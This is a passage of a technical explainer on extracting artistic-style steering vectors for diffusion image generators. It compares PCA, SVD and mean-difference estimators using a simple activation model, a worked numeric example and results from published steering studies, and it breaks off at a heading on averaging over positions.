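# Finding style steering directions in image models with PCA and SVD

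## Image generators, activations and steering vectors

Activation steering controls a neural network without retraining it by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models and later applied it to image generators, where one use is to produce pictures in a chosen style. The common approach compares the generator's activations on prompts that name the style with its activations on prompts that don't. Often, though, a person has a set of pictures whose shared style is hard to name, such as forty canvases by a minor painter. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) seem suited to that case, because both summarise a large table of numbers as a handful of directions. One could run the canvases through an image model, apply PCA to the resulting activations, and add the top direction to the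 model's activations as it generates new pictures. It is not obvious in advance whether that direction would capture the painter's style or the painter's favourite subjects.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model learns from spoiled pictures. During training, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues explain in *IP-Adapter* (2023), a fixed procedure mixes a real image with random noise:

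x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and a_t and s_t are preset numbers that reduce the image and increase the noise as the time step t rises. The network is trained to predict ε from the mixture by minimizing the squared error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) uses 28 such steps for one version of Flux.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters, and 4 for a faster version.

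Most systems now denoise a small code, called a "latent", instead of raw pixels. The code comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into the code and the other rebuilds the image from it. Shirvani (2026) traces this move from pixels to latents in *Image Generation Models*. Many newer generators also use flow matching instead of noise prediction. In flow matching, the network learns the velocity that carries a point along a straight line from noise to image. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) places both methods in one family. The difference hardly matters for steering, because both methods run one network repeatedly on a gradually clearer picture.

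A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In cross-attention layers, the network computes how relevant each vector is to each position in the image, then gives that position a weighted mix of the vectors. Many systems also run the network a second time without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions, a technique called classifier-free guidance.

Early text-to-image models mostly used a U-Net for denoising. A U-Net treats the picture as a grid, which it shrinks stage by stage and then enlarges, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. Newer models increasingly use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and passes the tokens through a long stack of similar blocks, each of which adds something to every token. Flux.1 has 57 blocks. In the first 19, text tokens and image tokens have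 separate streams that interact through joint attention. Flux.1 therefore has no separate cross-attention module, and, as Konovalova and colleagues point out, a steering method that acts on cross-attention in a U-Net cannot be applied to it unchanged.

### Activations and CLIP embeddings

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given input. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) uses Flux.1 at 1024 by 1024 pixels, where the image becomes 4,096 patches with 3,072 numbers each. That makes about 12.6 million numbers for one image at one block and one denoising step. To get a single vector per image, researchers have to pick a block and a step and then average over the patches. Alternatively, they can treat each patch as a separate data point. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a software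 toolkit for such experiments, which lets users read and alter activations in the text encoder and in the decoder that turns the finished code back into pixels, as well as in the denoising network.

CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, produces a much more compact summary of an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with their texts. The contrastive training objective pulls an image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of other texts. The resulting CLIP embedding is a single vector for a whole image or sentence, in a space that images and text share.

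That vector holds style as well as subject matter. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a diffusion model to turn CLIP image embeddings back into pictures. When they encoded a surrealist painting and decoded the embedding several times, the new versions kept the painting's clock and its surrealism while lesser details changed, so the embedding's thousand or so numbers evidently held both kinds of information.

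Their system, unCLIP, has two parts. A "prior" produces a plausible CLIP image embedding for a caption, and a diffusion decoder generates an image from that embedding. Kandinsky, an open family of generators that Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues presented in *Kandinsky* (2023), has the same two-part design. According to Hugging Face's *Kandinsky* documentation, the decoder in version 2.2 no longer accepts the prompt, only image embeddings. This makes the model convenient for steering experiments, because in ordinary text-to-image use the prompt affects the image only through one vector, and changing that vector affects the whole image.

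IP-Adapter lets text-to-image models also take CLIP image embeddings as input. A small trainable network converts the embedding into four tokens. Ye and colleagues add a second cross-attention layer next to each one for text. The new layer attends to the four image tokens, and the model sums the outputs of the two layers. Training updates only the new parts, about 22 million parameters, and leaves the original U-Net frozen. A prompt and a reference image can then both guide the generated picture.

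A CLIP embedding is technically an activation, since it is the CLIP encoder's final output. But it is very different from the activations inside a denoising network, which has a separate activation for each patch at each step. A direction that works in one space may not have a counterpart in the other.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector that one adds to a model's activations in order to change the output in a chosen way:

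h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model would have computed without steering, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A larger α moves the activation further along v, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. The model then continues its computation with h' in place of h.

Konovalova and colleagues compute the steering vector v from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They record the activations of the text tokens for both prompts, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over all the pairs. The elephant is in both prompts, so it largely cancels, and the mean difference represents the style. A vector computed at the first denoising step worked about as well as a separate vector for every step.

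PCA is already used to find steering vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes representation engineering, a method from work on language models that collects the same kind of paired differences but takes their first principal component instead of their average. Taking the differences removes most of the subject matter before PCA is applied. A folder of paintings doesn't provide such pairs, because there is no matching version of, say, Monet's water lilies without his style.

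The usual justification for adding one fixed vector is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a high-level concept as a direction in activation space. If that holds, a step along the "watercolour" direction makes a picture more like a watercolour whatever the picture shows. Experiments in CLIP space provide some support. Ramesh and colleagues took the difference between the text embeddings of two captions, one for a photo of a cat and one for an anime drawing of a cat. They then rotated the embedding of a cat photograph towards that difference, rather than simply adding it, and the decoded pictures changed gradually from photograph to drawing. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a single linear layer could replace the prior, which maps text embeddings to image embeddings. The linear layer gave the best score on FID, a measure of how far generated images differ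 statistically from real ones, although human judges preferred a more elaborate prior. A linear map fitted on only 500 pictures of cats still produced an astronaut on a horse. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how text and image embeddings relate, not how either encodes style.

However, an embedding can be moved only so far before image quality drops. The unCLIP decoder still produces recognisable pictures when given a text embedding in place of an image embedding, so it can handle inputs unlike those it was trained on. But in a small-scale test by Ramesh and colleagues, this substitution worsened FID from 7.99 to 16.55 (lower is better).

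Butt and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the hypothesis. They prompted Flux.1 for a series of intermediate states, such as hair ranging from straight through wavy to coily, and found that the activations for the middle states lie off the straight line between those for the two ends. So a concept can have a recognisable direction even if some steps along it don't give a sensible amount of the concept. For steering towards a style, the hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption that is good enough to try but liable to fail at some steering strengths.

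### What counts as a style

"Style" has no agreed technical meaning, but extracting it requires one. In *LouvreSAE*, Panda, Fein and colleagues (2025) propose a definition that a computer can apply: style is the part of a model's representation that stays constant across an artist's body of work while the subjects vary. This definition omits intention and period, which an art historian might include, but one can test a set of activations against it.

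It also rules out working from a single picture. In *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance*, Makino, Yamaguchi and Sakai (2025) give the example of an illustration of an orange tabby cat, where it is unclear from the image alone whether a user wants the stripes, the cat's shape or the drawing style. To narrow the choice, their method compares the embeddings of two references number by number, treats the numbers that nearly agree as the shared part, and copies only those into the embedding of a third image. With two elaborate illustrations as references, this gave a picture of a cat the anime look that both illustrations shared.

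More pictures help only if their subjects differ. If every canvas in the set shows a haystack, the haystack is as constant as the brushwork, and no calculation on those canvases alone can separate them. Real collections have a milder version of this problem. Impressionist brushwork, as Panda and colleagues note, appears mostly in pictures of landscapes, gardens and parks, so a model will tend to encode the brushwork and the greenery together. Whoever assembles a style set therefore has to choose pictures with varied subjects, even if the painter's own work was less varied.

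### PCA, SVD and sparse autoencoders

PCA and SVD both start from a table with one row per image and one column per number in the activation, and both return an ordered list of directions at right angles to one another. PCA ranks its directions, called principal components, by how widely the images' activations spread around their average along each one. SVD ranks its directions the same way but measures from zero instead of from the average.

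Suppose each activation had only three numbers, so that every image were a point in a room, and the points formed a long, thin cloud near the ceiling in one corner. PCA measures from the middle of the cloud, and its first direction runs along the cloud's length. SVD measures from the point where all three numbers are zero, say the opposite corner of the floor, and its first direction points roughly from there towards the cloud. Centring the data moves the middle of the cloud to that corner, and the two methods then return the same directions.

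A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions by learning to encode activations and rebuild them from the code. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a smaller code, but an SAE's code is usually much larger than the activation, and only a few of its entries can be active for any one input. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, so the network rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each will represent one recognisable thing, such as a watercolour texture. Users can then steer the model by strengthening a feature or switching it off. An SAE must first be trained on a large set of activations, whereas PCA needs only the style set and usually finishes in seconds.

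The first principal component of a set of images that share a style may capture their subjects rather than the style, because it is the direction along which the set varies most, while the style is what stays constant. Ramesh and colleagues report a result consistent with this concern. They rebuilt CLIP embeddings of ordinary images from increasing numbers of principal components and decoded the results. The earliest components fixed the types of object in the scene, and later ones added their exact shapes. These components came from images in general rather than from a style set, so they do not settle the question.

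## What PCA and SVD return for images in one style

A simple model of activations is enough to work out which direction each method returns for a style set. Suppose the activation of every picture in the set has three parts:

a = μ + s + c

Here μ is the average activation over images in general. The style shift s is what the style adds, and it is the same for every picture in the set. It expresses Panda and colleagues' definition of style in symbols. The content deviation c is what varies from picture to picture, such as subject, layout and lighting, and it averages to zero over the set. Neutral pictures have no style shift, so their activations are μ + c.

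The covariance matrix Σ of c gives the variance of content along every direction in activation space. Its top eigenvalue, λ, is the largest of these variances. The corresponding direction might, for example, separate portraits from landscapes.

This model is a simplification because it assumes that style and content add up without affecting each other and that every picture has the same amount of style.

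### What each method maximises

Take a direction w of length one and measure how far each activation extends along it, a number written w·a. SVD returns the w for which the squares of these numbers have the largest average. For any list of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. SVD therefore maximises

(w·m)² + variance of w·a

where m is the average of all the rows in the table. PCA subtracts m from every row first, which removes the first term and leaves only the variance. So the result depends on what is left of the average when the calculation starts.

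### Using the style set alone

The average activation of the style set is μ + s. Centred PCA subtracts this average, which removes the style term s and leaves only the content term c. A stronger style would therefore give the same components. Later components don't recover the style either, because every component is a direction in which content varies.

Style survives centring only if some pictures show it more strongly than others, as a painter's early and late canvases might. The style term is then t·s, where the strength t differs between pictures, and the set varies along s by the variance of t times |s|². This variance must exceed λ for style to be the first component.

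If SVD is applied to the raw activations without centring, m is μ + s, and the first direction depends on how the squared length of the average compares with the content variance. By the bound in Kim and You's *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023), the first direction has a cosine of at least 0.95 with the average (1 would mean the same direction) once the squared length of the average is about ten times λ. Adding images makes little difference to whether this condition is met, because the sums of squares in their formula also grow with the number of images. Kim and You suggest instead that more data makes the condition easier to meet. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes the first uncentred direction as almost collinear with the average in practice.

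The average contains s, but it also contains μ, which is often much larger. If μ is ten times as long as s and at right angles to it, the average has a cosine of 0.10 with s. Adding the average's direction to a new picture's activations would mostly add what all pictures have in common.

Using the second singular vector instead of the first doesn't solve the problem. When the first vector lines up with the average, the second matches the first component of centred PCA, which again captures content. The average is worth keeping for other purposes. *Discriminant analysis based on projection onto generalized difference subspace* (2019) deliberately omits centring when it builds a set of directions for each class of images.

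### Adding a neutral set

We can estimate μ from a set of neutral pictures, subtract the estimate from every activation in the style set, and apply SVD without further centring. The remaining average is s, so SVD finds the direction w that maximises (w·s)² plus the content variance along w. If s is at right angles to every direction in which content varies, this total is |s|² along s and at most λ along any content direction. SVD then returns the style direction if |s|² is greater than λ, and otherwise returns the strongest content direction, which contains no style.

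Real style directions are unlikely to be so separate from content. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls two features entangled when their directions are not at right angles. Its example is word embeddings where moving along the gender direction also changes the profession. When style and content are entangled, SVD returns a blend of the two. If the style direction and the main content direction were 45 degrees apart and equally strong, the first singular vector would lie halfway between them.

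Standard PCA routines centre their input, so running one after subtracting μ also subtracts the remaining average, s. The result is the same as without a neutral set. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post about a library that makes steering vectors for language models, describes nearly the same problem. In its example, the positive prompt stayed fixed while the negative one varied, and the library's PCA function received the differences in activations. The function subtracted the average difference, which contained the concept. The direction it returned had a cosine of 1.000 at every layer with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone.

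Another option is to pool the style and neutral sets and apply centred PCA, which researchers have done to steer diffusion transformers with pairs of prompts. If the two sets are the same size, the overall average is μ + s/2. The style and neutral pictures sit half a style shift on either side of it, so the variance along s is |s|²/4. If s is again at right angles to the content directions, pooled PCA returns the style only when |s|²/4 exceeds λ, so the style shift must be at least twice as long as the previous method required.

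The style is harder to find by pooling when the two sets differ in size. Yata and Aoshima (2015), in *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data*, give the general formula for the variance between two groups, which is the squared distance between their averages times the two groups' shares of the data. Forty paintings and 400 photographs have shares of 1/11 and 10/11, so the product of the shares is about 1/12, compared with 1/4 for equal sets. A larger neutral set therefore reduces the variance between the groups, although it gives a better estimate of μ.

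*Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017) derives a similar condition for two classes whose averages differ along one of the directions of variation within the classes. The variation already present along that direction then helps it meet the condition. The paper adds that in most classification problems, the variance between classes is larger than the variance within them. I don't expect this to hold for a well-chosen style set, because its subjects are deliberately varied, which makes λ large.

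Matched pairs would remove the difficulty. If each style picture had a neutral counterpart with the same content, subtracting the neutral activation from the style activation would leave exactly s, and uncentred SVD of the differences would return s. Centring the differences first would remove s and leave only any small mismatches within the pairs.

The simplest estimator is the mean difference, which is the average of the style set minus the average of the neutral set. In the model it equals (μ + s) − μ = s, however small s is and however widely content varies. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) applies the same idea to text, subtracting a general average from the average over a target dataset.

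The mean difference depends on the content averaging out. If half the paintings show gardens and few of the neutral pictures do, some of the garden content remains in the result. Varied subjects make the content more likely to cancel in the mean difference, but the variance they add makes it harder for PCA to find the style.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have just three numbers, for style, subject and lighting, and that μ is zero. The style set has four pictures:

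(2, 3, 0), (2, −3, 0), (2, 0, 1), (2, 0, −1)

The four neutral pictures match the styled ones except that their first coordinate is 0. The style shift s is (2, 0, 0), so |s|² is 4. The variance is 18/4 = 4.5 for subject, which is λ, and 0.5 for lighting.

The three axes are uncorrelated in this example, so the leading direction is the axis with the largest sum of squares. Without centring, the sums for style, subject and lighting are 16, 18 and 2. Centring changes the first number of every picture from 2 to 0, so the sums become 0, 18 and 2. For the pooled sets, the average is (1, 0, 0), so all eight pictures are one unit from it along the style axis, and the sums are 8, 36 and 4. The subject axis is the leading direction in all three cases. The matched differences are all (2, 0, 0), so their sums are 16, 0 and 0, and the leading direction is the style axis.

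The table repeats the calculation with the variation in subject reduced from ±3 to ±2 and then to ±1. Each cell gives the totals for style, subject and lighting, followed by the direction with the largest total.

| Estimator | Subject at ±3 | Subject at ±2 | Subject at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD after subtracting μ | 16, 18, 2: subject | 16, 8, 2: style | 16, 2, 2: style |
| Centred PCA of the style set | 0, 18, 2: subject | 0, 8, 2: subject | 0, 2, 2: subject and lighting tie |
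| Centred PCA of both sets pooled | 8, 36, 4: subject | 8, 16, 4: subject | 8, 4, 4: style |
| Uncentred SVD of matched differences | 16, 0, 0: style | 16, 0, 0: style | 16, 0, 0: style |
| Centred PCA of matched differences | 0, 0, 0: no direction | 0, 0, 0: no direction | 0, 0, 0: no direction |

At ±2, λ falls to 2. This is less than |s|², which is 4, so SVD finds the style once μ is removed. Pooling still fails because λ is greater than |s|²/4, which is 1. At ±1, λ is 0.5, so pooling works too. Centred PCA of the style set never finds the style, and in the last column it could equally well return subject, lighting or any mixture of the two. The mean difference is (2, 0, 0) throughout.

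Two changes to the example show the remaining problems. If we add a fourth number that equals 10 in every picture, to stand for a large μ, raw SVD returns a direction proportional to (2, 0, 0, 10), which has a cosine of about 0.2 with the style. If we instead keep three numbers and raise the subject value of every style picture by 1, as if the painter mildly preferred the countryside, the mean difference becomes (2, 1, 0). Its cosine with the true style is still about 0.89, but adding it to a portrait would also add some countryside.

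### Sign, number of components and noise

If v is a valid principal component, so is −v, and software may return either. The sign matters for steering because if v pushes images toward the style, −v pushes them away from it.

One can fix the sign of v by comparing the two sets' average projections onto v and flipping v if the neutral set's is larger. The difference between those averages is v·(mean difference), so anyone who can fix the sign this way already has the mean difference and can also use it to check the component. If its cosine with v is close to zero, the component has little to do with style. The sign can't be fixed this way with the style set alone. Both ends of a centred component lie within the style, so adding more of it might produce portraits in one run and landscapes in another.

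PCA also discards the length of the shift. Its components have length one by convention, whereas the mean difference keeps the shift's length, so steering with it at strength 1 moves an average neutral picture to the average of the style set.

Centred activations from N images have at most N − 1 components with any variance, as Yata and Aoshima note, because the activations sum to zero and the last one is therefore fixed by the others. Forty paintings give at most 39 components, however many numbers each activation has. All 39 are combinations of differences between paintings. In the model those differences contain no s, so no weighting of the components can produce s.

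*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) makes the same counting argument but uses PCA differently. The method groups the source and target activations into K clusters each and computes a steering vector from every source cluster to every target cluster. It keeps the weighted average of these vectors and applies PCA only to their deviations from it, which span at most 2K − 2 dimensions. The average gives the overall shift, and the components adjust it for each input.

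With far more dimensions than images, even the content directions may be unreliable. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, studied PCA as the number of dimensions grows and the number of samples stays fixed. If the leading variance is large enough compared with the others, the first component converges to the true direction. If not, it tends towards a right angle with it, the largest possible error. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) finds that estimates stay wrong even when samples and dimensions grow in proportion, because the noise "does not average out".

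The reason is that the noise from thousands of dimensions is concentrated in a few components when there are only a few images. According to Jung and Marron's theorem, when no direction dominates, each component of the sample has a variance of roughly the total variance divided by the number of images. With 40 images and independent noise of variance 1 in each of Flux.1's 3,072 dimensions, a real direction would have to stand out against a variance of about 77. For a CLIP embedding of about a thousand numbers, the figure would be around 25. Real activations have correlated dimensions, so these figures are only rough guides.

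PCA can still find a pattern if it is strong enough. Jung and Marron give an example with 56 patients and 2,530 genes in which the differences between four kinds of lung tissue dominate the first three components. Yata and Aoshima proved that when two groups are pooled, the first component approaches the line between their averages if the squared distance between those averages is large compared with every variance within the groups. Gene data from two types of tumour matched their theory. In a set of paintings, the groups that differ most may be portraits and landscapes, so the first component may reflect subject matter rather than style.

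Noise affects the mean difference too. With N style pictures and M neutral ones, its typical error is √(1/N + 1/M) times the typical length of c, a single picture's deviation from its set's average. The error is 22 per cent of that length with 40 pictures in each set, and 17 per cent if the neutral set is raised to 400. An error of this size would hide a much shorter style shift, but the mean difference would still be s plus a random error, whereas a principal component would switch to the strongest content direction.

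You can test whether a direction is noise by computing it separately on two halves of the data and comparing the results. In *Two bugs in repeng*, directions from the library's PCA function had an agreement score of only about 0.1 to 0.4 between halves, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference. Good agreement doesn't prove that a direction represents style, because a direction for strong content would also be stable.

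The same post describes a second source of instability, the library's default SVD setting. For activations with more than 500 dimensions, this setting used a randomised version of SVD with no fixed seed, so identical inputs gave different vectors. For weak concepts, the cosine similarity between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Requesting the full SVD calculation fixed this.

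### The two PCA recipes in EasySteer

Small differences in how you prepare the pairs can determine whether PCA returns the concept at all. EasySteer (Xu, Mei et al., 2025), a framework for steering language models, offers two recipes. Both start from pairs of a positive example with the concept and a negative example without it.

"Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members and applies PCA to the resulting vectors. A pair with difference d becomes d/2 and −d/2, which sum to zero, so the vectors have an average of zero and the centring inside PCA changes nothing. Center PCA is therefore equivalent to uncentred SVD of the differences, and for perfectly matched pairs it returns s.

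"Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the differences. Here the usual centring step matters because it subtracts the average difference, which is the concept. Under the model, Diff PCA therefore removes the style that the other recipe returns, even though the two recipes look almost the same. If the pairs were perfectly matched, nothing would remain. With imperfect pairs, the result describes how the pairs differ from one another.

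For both recipes, Xu and colleagues choose the sign by the rule above, comparing the average projections of the positive and negative examples. They tested PCA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but didn't distinguish the two recipes in the results. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.55 to 62.67 per cent, while the mean difference raised it to 56.79. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the mean difference scored higher, with 60.10 against 59.24 for PCA. So PCA on paired data can beat the mean difference, which the simple model doesn't predict.

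Collected artworks have no neutral versions with the same content. One could pair each painting with a random photograph, but then the content would not cancel. Each difference would be s plus the painting's content minus the photograph's content, with twice the content variance of a single picture. Diff PCA would return the main content direction. Center PCA would return the style only if |s|² exceeded 2λ, again assuming that style is at right angles to content. This threshold is lower than the 4λ for pooling but higher than the λ for subtracting the neutral average and applying SVD.

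### The theorem on the mean of differences

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer a formal argument for using the mean difference. They worked on language models, but the mathematics applies to any activations. For a positive activation h₊ and its negative partner h₋, they look for the fixed vector v that makes the average of

|h₊ − h₋ − v|²

as small as possible. In words, v should carry each negative activation as close as it can to its positive partner. Their theorem says that the best v is the average of h₊ − h₋. It requires only that the data come in pairs and that both kinds of activation have finite averages. There is no assumption about the shape of the distributions or about right angles between style and content.

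The average of a set of points is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to them. Here the points are the differences d, with average d̄, and their mean squared distance from v is the sum of |d̄ − v|² and the average of |d − d̄|². The first term is zero when v equals d̄, and the second doesn't depend on v.

Im and Li also compare the methods in an ideal case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean of differences recovers that vector. PCA of the differences is undefined because they have no variance, and in their illustration PCA of the pooled activations gives a direction almost at right angles to the correct one. They also consider a classifier trained to tell positive from negative activations. Starting from zero, its first training step points in roughly the right direction, but later steps can drift, and the resulting vector may have the wrong length.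 Their experimental results on a language model were mostly consistent with this ranking.

The theorem concerns squared distance between activations, and the closest activation doesn't necessarily give the most convincing picture. It also guarantees the best result only on average, not for each input, and a few outliers can change the average a lot. Most importantly, it compares fixed shifts only with one another. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a simple shift is easy to estimate from little data but fits poorly if the change it has to produce is more complicated.

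Artworks don't need to be paired with neutral pictures. The average of h₊ − h₋ equals the average of h₊ minus the average of h₋, so the vector is the same however the pictures are paired, or if they aren't paired at all. But the theorem's result is weaker when the pictures don't match. With matched pairs, the best shift turns a neutral picture into the same picture in the style, whereas with unmatched sets it moves neutral pictures towards the paintings in general. If the paintings show gardens and the photographs show streets, the best shift includes the gardens as well as the style.

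## From a set of images to a steered picture

Anyone who wants to steer with a style vector has to choose pictures, get activations from them, pick a layer and a denoising step, compute a direction, set its sign and length, add it during generation and measure the result. Content can get into the vector at almost every stage.

The fullest account of this procedure with PCA comes from researchers who steered PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. They wrote pairs of prompts rather than collecting artworks. For each concept, such as happiness or watercolour style, they used 35 pairs that described the same scene with and without the concept. Their PCA results are only qualitative, consisting of pictures generated at increasing steering strengths. The experiments are therefore a good guide to the steps but weak evidence about how well those steps work on a folder of paintings.

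*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations instead of applying PCA. Konovalova and colleagues also average, but they work on the text tokens of Flux.1. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) starts from real, labelled images, so it is closest to the case of forty canvases by a minor painter. It finds the direction with a recursive feature machine, a predictor that is refitted several times, giving more weight each time to the activation directions that separate the target images from the rest.

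| Method | Source of activations | Where recorded | Direction | Steps steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt experiments | 35 prompt pairs | Cross-attention outputs, averaged over patches | First principal component of both sets pooled | All, with a vector for each step |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | Images generated from prompt pairs | Cross-attention outputs, averaged over patches | Mean difference | All, with a vector for each step |
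| Konovalova and colleagues | 20 to 135 prompt pairs | Text tokens leaving 19 blocks | Mean difference | All, with one vector from the first step |
| Wang and colleagues | Real images with added noise | Usually one U-Net block, all positions kept | Learned from labels | Mostly middle and late |

### Choosing the pictures

Varied subjects help keep a style direction from also encoding subject matter. In the collection of celebrity portraits used by Wang and colleagues, 97 per cent of the blond people are women, so a "blond" direction can also encode gender. When they steered towards blond men, who make up 1 per cent of the collection, a classifier found both attributes in 68.4 per cent of the results, compared with 98.4 per cent for men with other hair colours. Similarly, if a painter nearly always painted gardens, a direction for that painter's style can also encode gardens.

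What the vector represents also depends on the neutral set. If the neutral images are photographs, the difference between the sets includes everything that distinguishes paintings from photographs, so much of the vector may represent painting in general. If they are other painters' work, the features common to paintings cancel out, leaving what distinguishes this painter. This second vector would suit prompts that already ask for an oil painting.

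To see whether 35 pairs were enough, the PixArt researchers computed the mean difference from the first five pairs, added the others one at a time, and tracked the cosine between the running mean and the final one. This test is lenient because the final mean includes the same pairs as the running mean. Even if the differences were pure noise in many dimensions, the cosine after k pairs would be about √(k/35), rising from 0.38 at five pairs to 0.93 at thirty. The split-half comparison described earlier is a stricter check.

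### Obtaining the activations

The simplest option is to run each picture through CLIP's image encoder, which returns one vector per picture and doesn't require choosing a layer, step or noise level. The resulting direction only works with generators that accept CLIP embeddings, such as Kandinsky or a model fitted with IP-Adapter.

One can get activations from inside the denoising network by mixing each real picture with noise, as in training, and running the network on it once. Wang and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image U-Net, with about 600 photographs that had a shallow depth of field (a sharp subject against a blurred background) and about 600 that had a deep one. Depth of field resembles style because it concerns how a picture is rendered, and captions rarely mention it. They generated 100 pictures from 25 ordinary captions with and without steering.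 Steering made the backgrounds 27.6 per cent less sharp on average and raised the ratio of foreground to background sharpness from 2.25 to 2.58. Real images can therefore supply a usable direction for a visual property, at least when the direction is learned from hundreds of examples.

The amount of noise matters. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the same researchers trained simple classifiers to read a picture's class from the activations. The classifiers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy at low noise but were close to guessing at high noise. However, activations recorded while the model generated its own pictures predicted the class of the finished picture even at high noise. This is probably because heavy noise hides a real picture almost completely, whereas in their sampler the starting noise already determines what the model will draw. Steering accuracy held up for directions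 learned at noise-to-signal ratios between 0.6 and 2 and dropped at 5. For paintings, this favours light or moderate noise, which is also more likely to preserve fine marks such as brushstrokes.

The added noise also varies between pictures, and with only forty canvases PCA might pick some of it up. Averaging each canvas over several random draws of noise would reduce this effect. Konovalova and colleagues deal with the same problem in generated data by giving both prompts of a pair the same random seed.

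The remaining option is to record activations while the model generates pictures from prompts, as in the PixArt experiments and CASteer. This gives matched pairs without extra work and avoids any mismatch between recording and steering. However, it requires a prompt that makes the model produce the style, and a user who wants the style of an obscure painter doesn't have one.

### Choosing the layer

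The PixArt researchers and Gaintseva and colleagues both record the outputs of cross-attention layers because the prompt enters the network there. This works poorly for collected paintings. The outputs are mixes of vectors computed from the prompt, so adding the word "watercolour" to a prompt changes the mix. But if forty paintings all go through the network with an empty prompt, their outputs mix the same vectors and differ only in the proportions, so they can carry little information about style. The output of a whole block is more promising because it also includes what the network has computed from the picture itself.

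Konovalova and colleagues give another argument for using block outputs. A block adds an update to the activation it receives. If the styled and neutral activations already differ before the block, a vector computed from the updates alone leaves out that difference, while one computed from the outputs includes it.

The block to steer has to be chosen by experiment. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues steered three parts of a U-Net and measured how many of the pictures belonged to the intended class. The figure was 97.9 per cent for the last encoder block before the bottleneck (the narrowest part of the network), 95.4 per cent for a decoder block, and only 47.4 per cent for the bottleneck itself. They suggest that the bottleneck's 4 by 4 grid is too coarse and that the shortcuts between encoder and decoder carry unsteered information around it.

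A block where a classifier separates the two sets well is not necessarily a good block to steer. Konovalova and colleagues found that a linear classifier perfectly separated prompts with the cartoon dog Snoopy from prompts without him at all 19 of the Flux.1 blocks they steer. They then subtracted the Snoopy vector in different groups of blocks and used CLIP to score how well the pictures still matched a Snoopy prompt. Steering the early blocks lowered the score from 28.0 to 21.7, while steering the middle blocks lowered it to 24.9 and the late blocks only to 26.2.

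The best place to intervene can even vary with the prompt. Prakash and colleagues trained a small intervention to add glasses to pictures made by SDXL-Turbo, a fast U-Net model. It worked in the encoder blocks for Simba, but the decoder blocks were best for Jack Sparrow. Because a style may be applied to many subjects, it is safer to choose the block by testing a range of prompts.

### One direction for every denoising step?

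Using a separate vector for each layer and step takes a lot of storage and, with real images, would mean repeating the noising at every level. Konovalova's and Wang's teams report that a single direction can be reused across steps, but they give different reasons why.

In the four-step version of Flux.1, one vector from the first step lowered the Snoopy score to 18.7, and so did separate vectors for each step. Steering only the first two steps gave 18.8. Steering only the last two gave 26.5, the same score Konovalova and colleagues got by steering a summary embedding of the prompt and leaving the blocks alone, so the late steps contributed nothing. The directions do drift, and their cosine with the first-step vector is high at the second step and lower at the third and fourth. The drift is harmless because by then the text tokens barely influence the picture. In an analysis they cite, text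 features account for 89.9 per cent of the influence in the first step and 5.4 per cent in the last.

Wang and colleagues found almost the reverse. On CIFAR-10, steering through all 100 steps gave 94.3 per cent accuracy. Steering through the second half alone gave 90.2 per cent, and through the first half only 24.2 per cent. Directions learned at low noise resembled those learned at moderate noise but not those learned at high noise. Steering only near the noise level where they had learned the direction also failed, giving 13.4 per cent, because the effect needs many steps to build up. Accuracy rose from 35.2 per cent with ten late steps to 75.6 per cent with thirty.

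These results are compatible because one vector acts on text, which matters early, while the other acts on image features recorded under light noise, which don't resemble the activations at the start of generation. A vector from noised paintings is of the second kind, so it makes sense to try the middle and late steps first.

Steering the early steps can also change the content of the picture. *Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion*, a hands-on guide to CASteer, adds an anime vector to a picture of a sitting labrador over 20 steps. In its examples, stronger steering changed the dog's posture as well as the drawing style. Leaving the first two steps unsteered kept the original composition better, and starting halfway had almost no effect. These are one person's impressions from a few prompts, but they fit the usual account of diffusion, in which the layout forms before the details.

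### Averaging over positions

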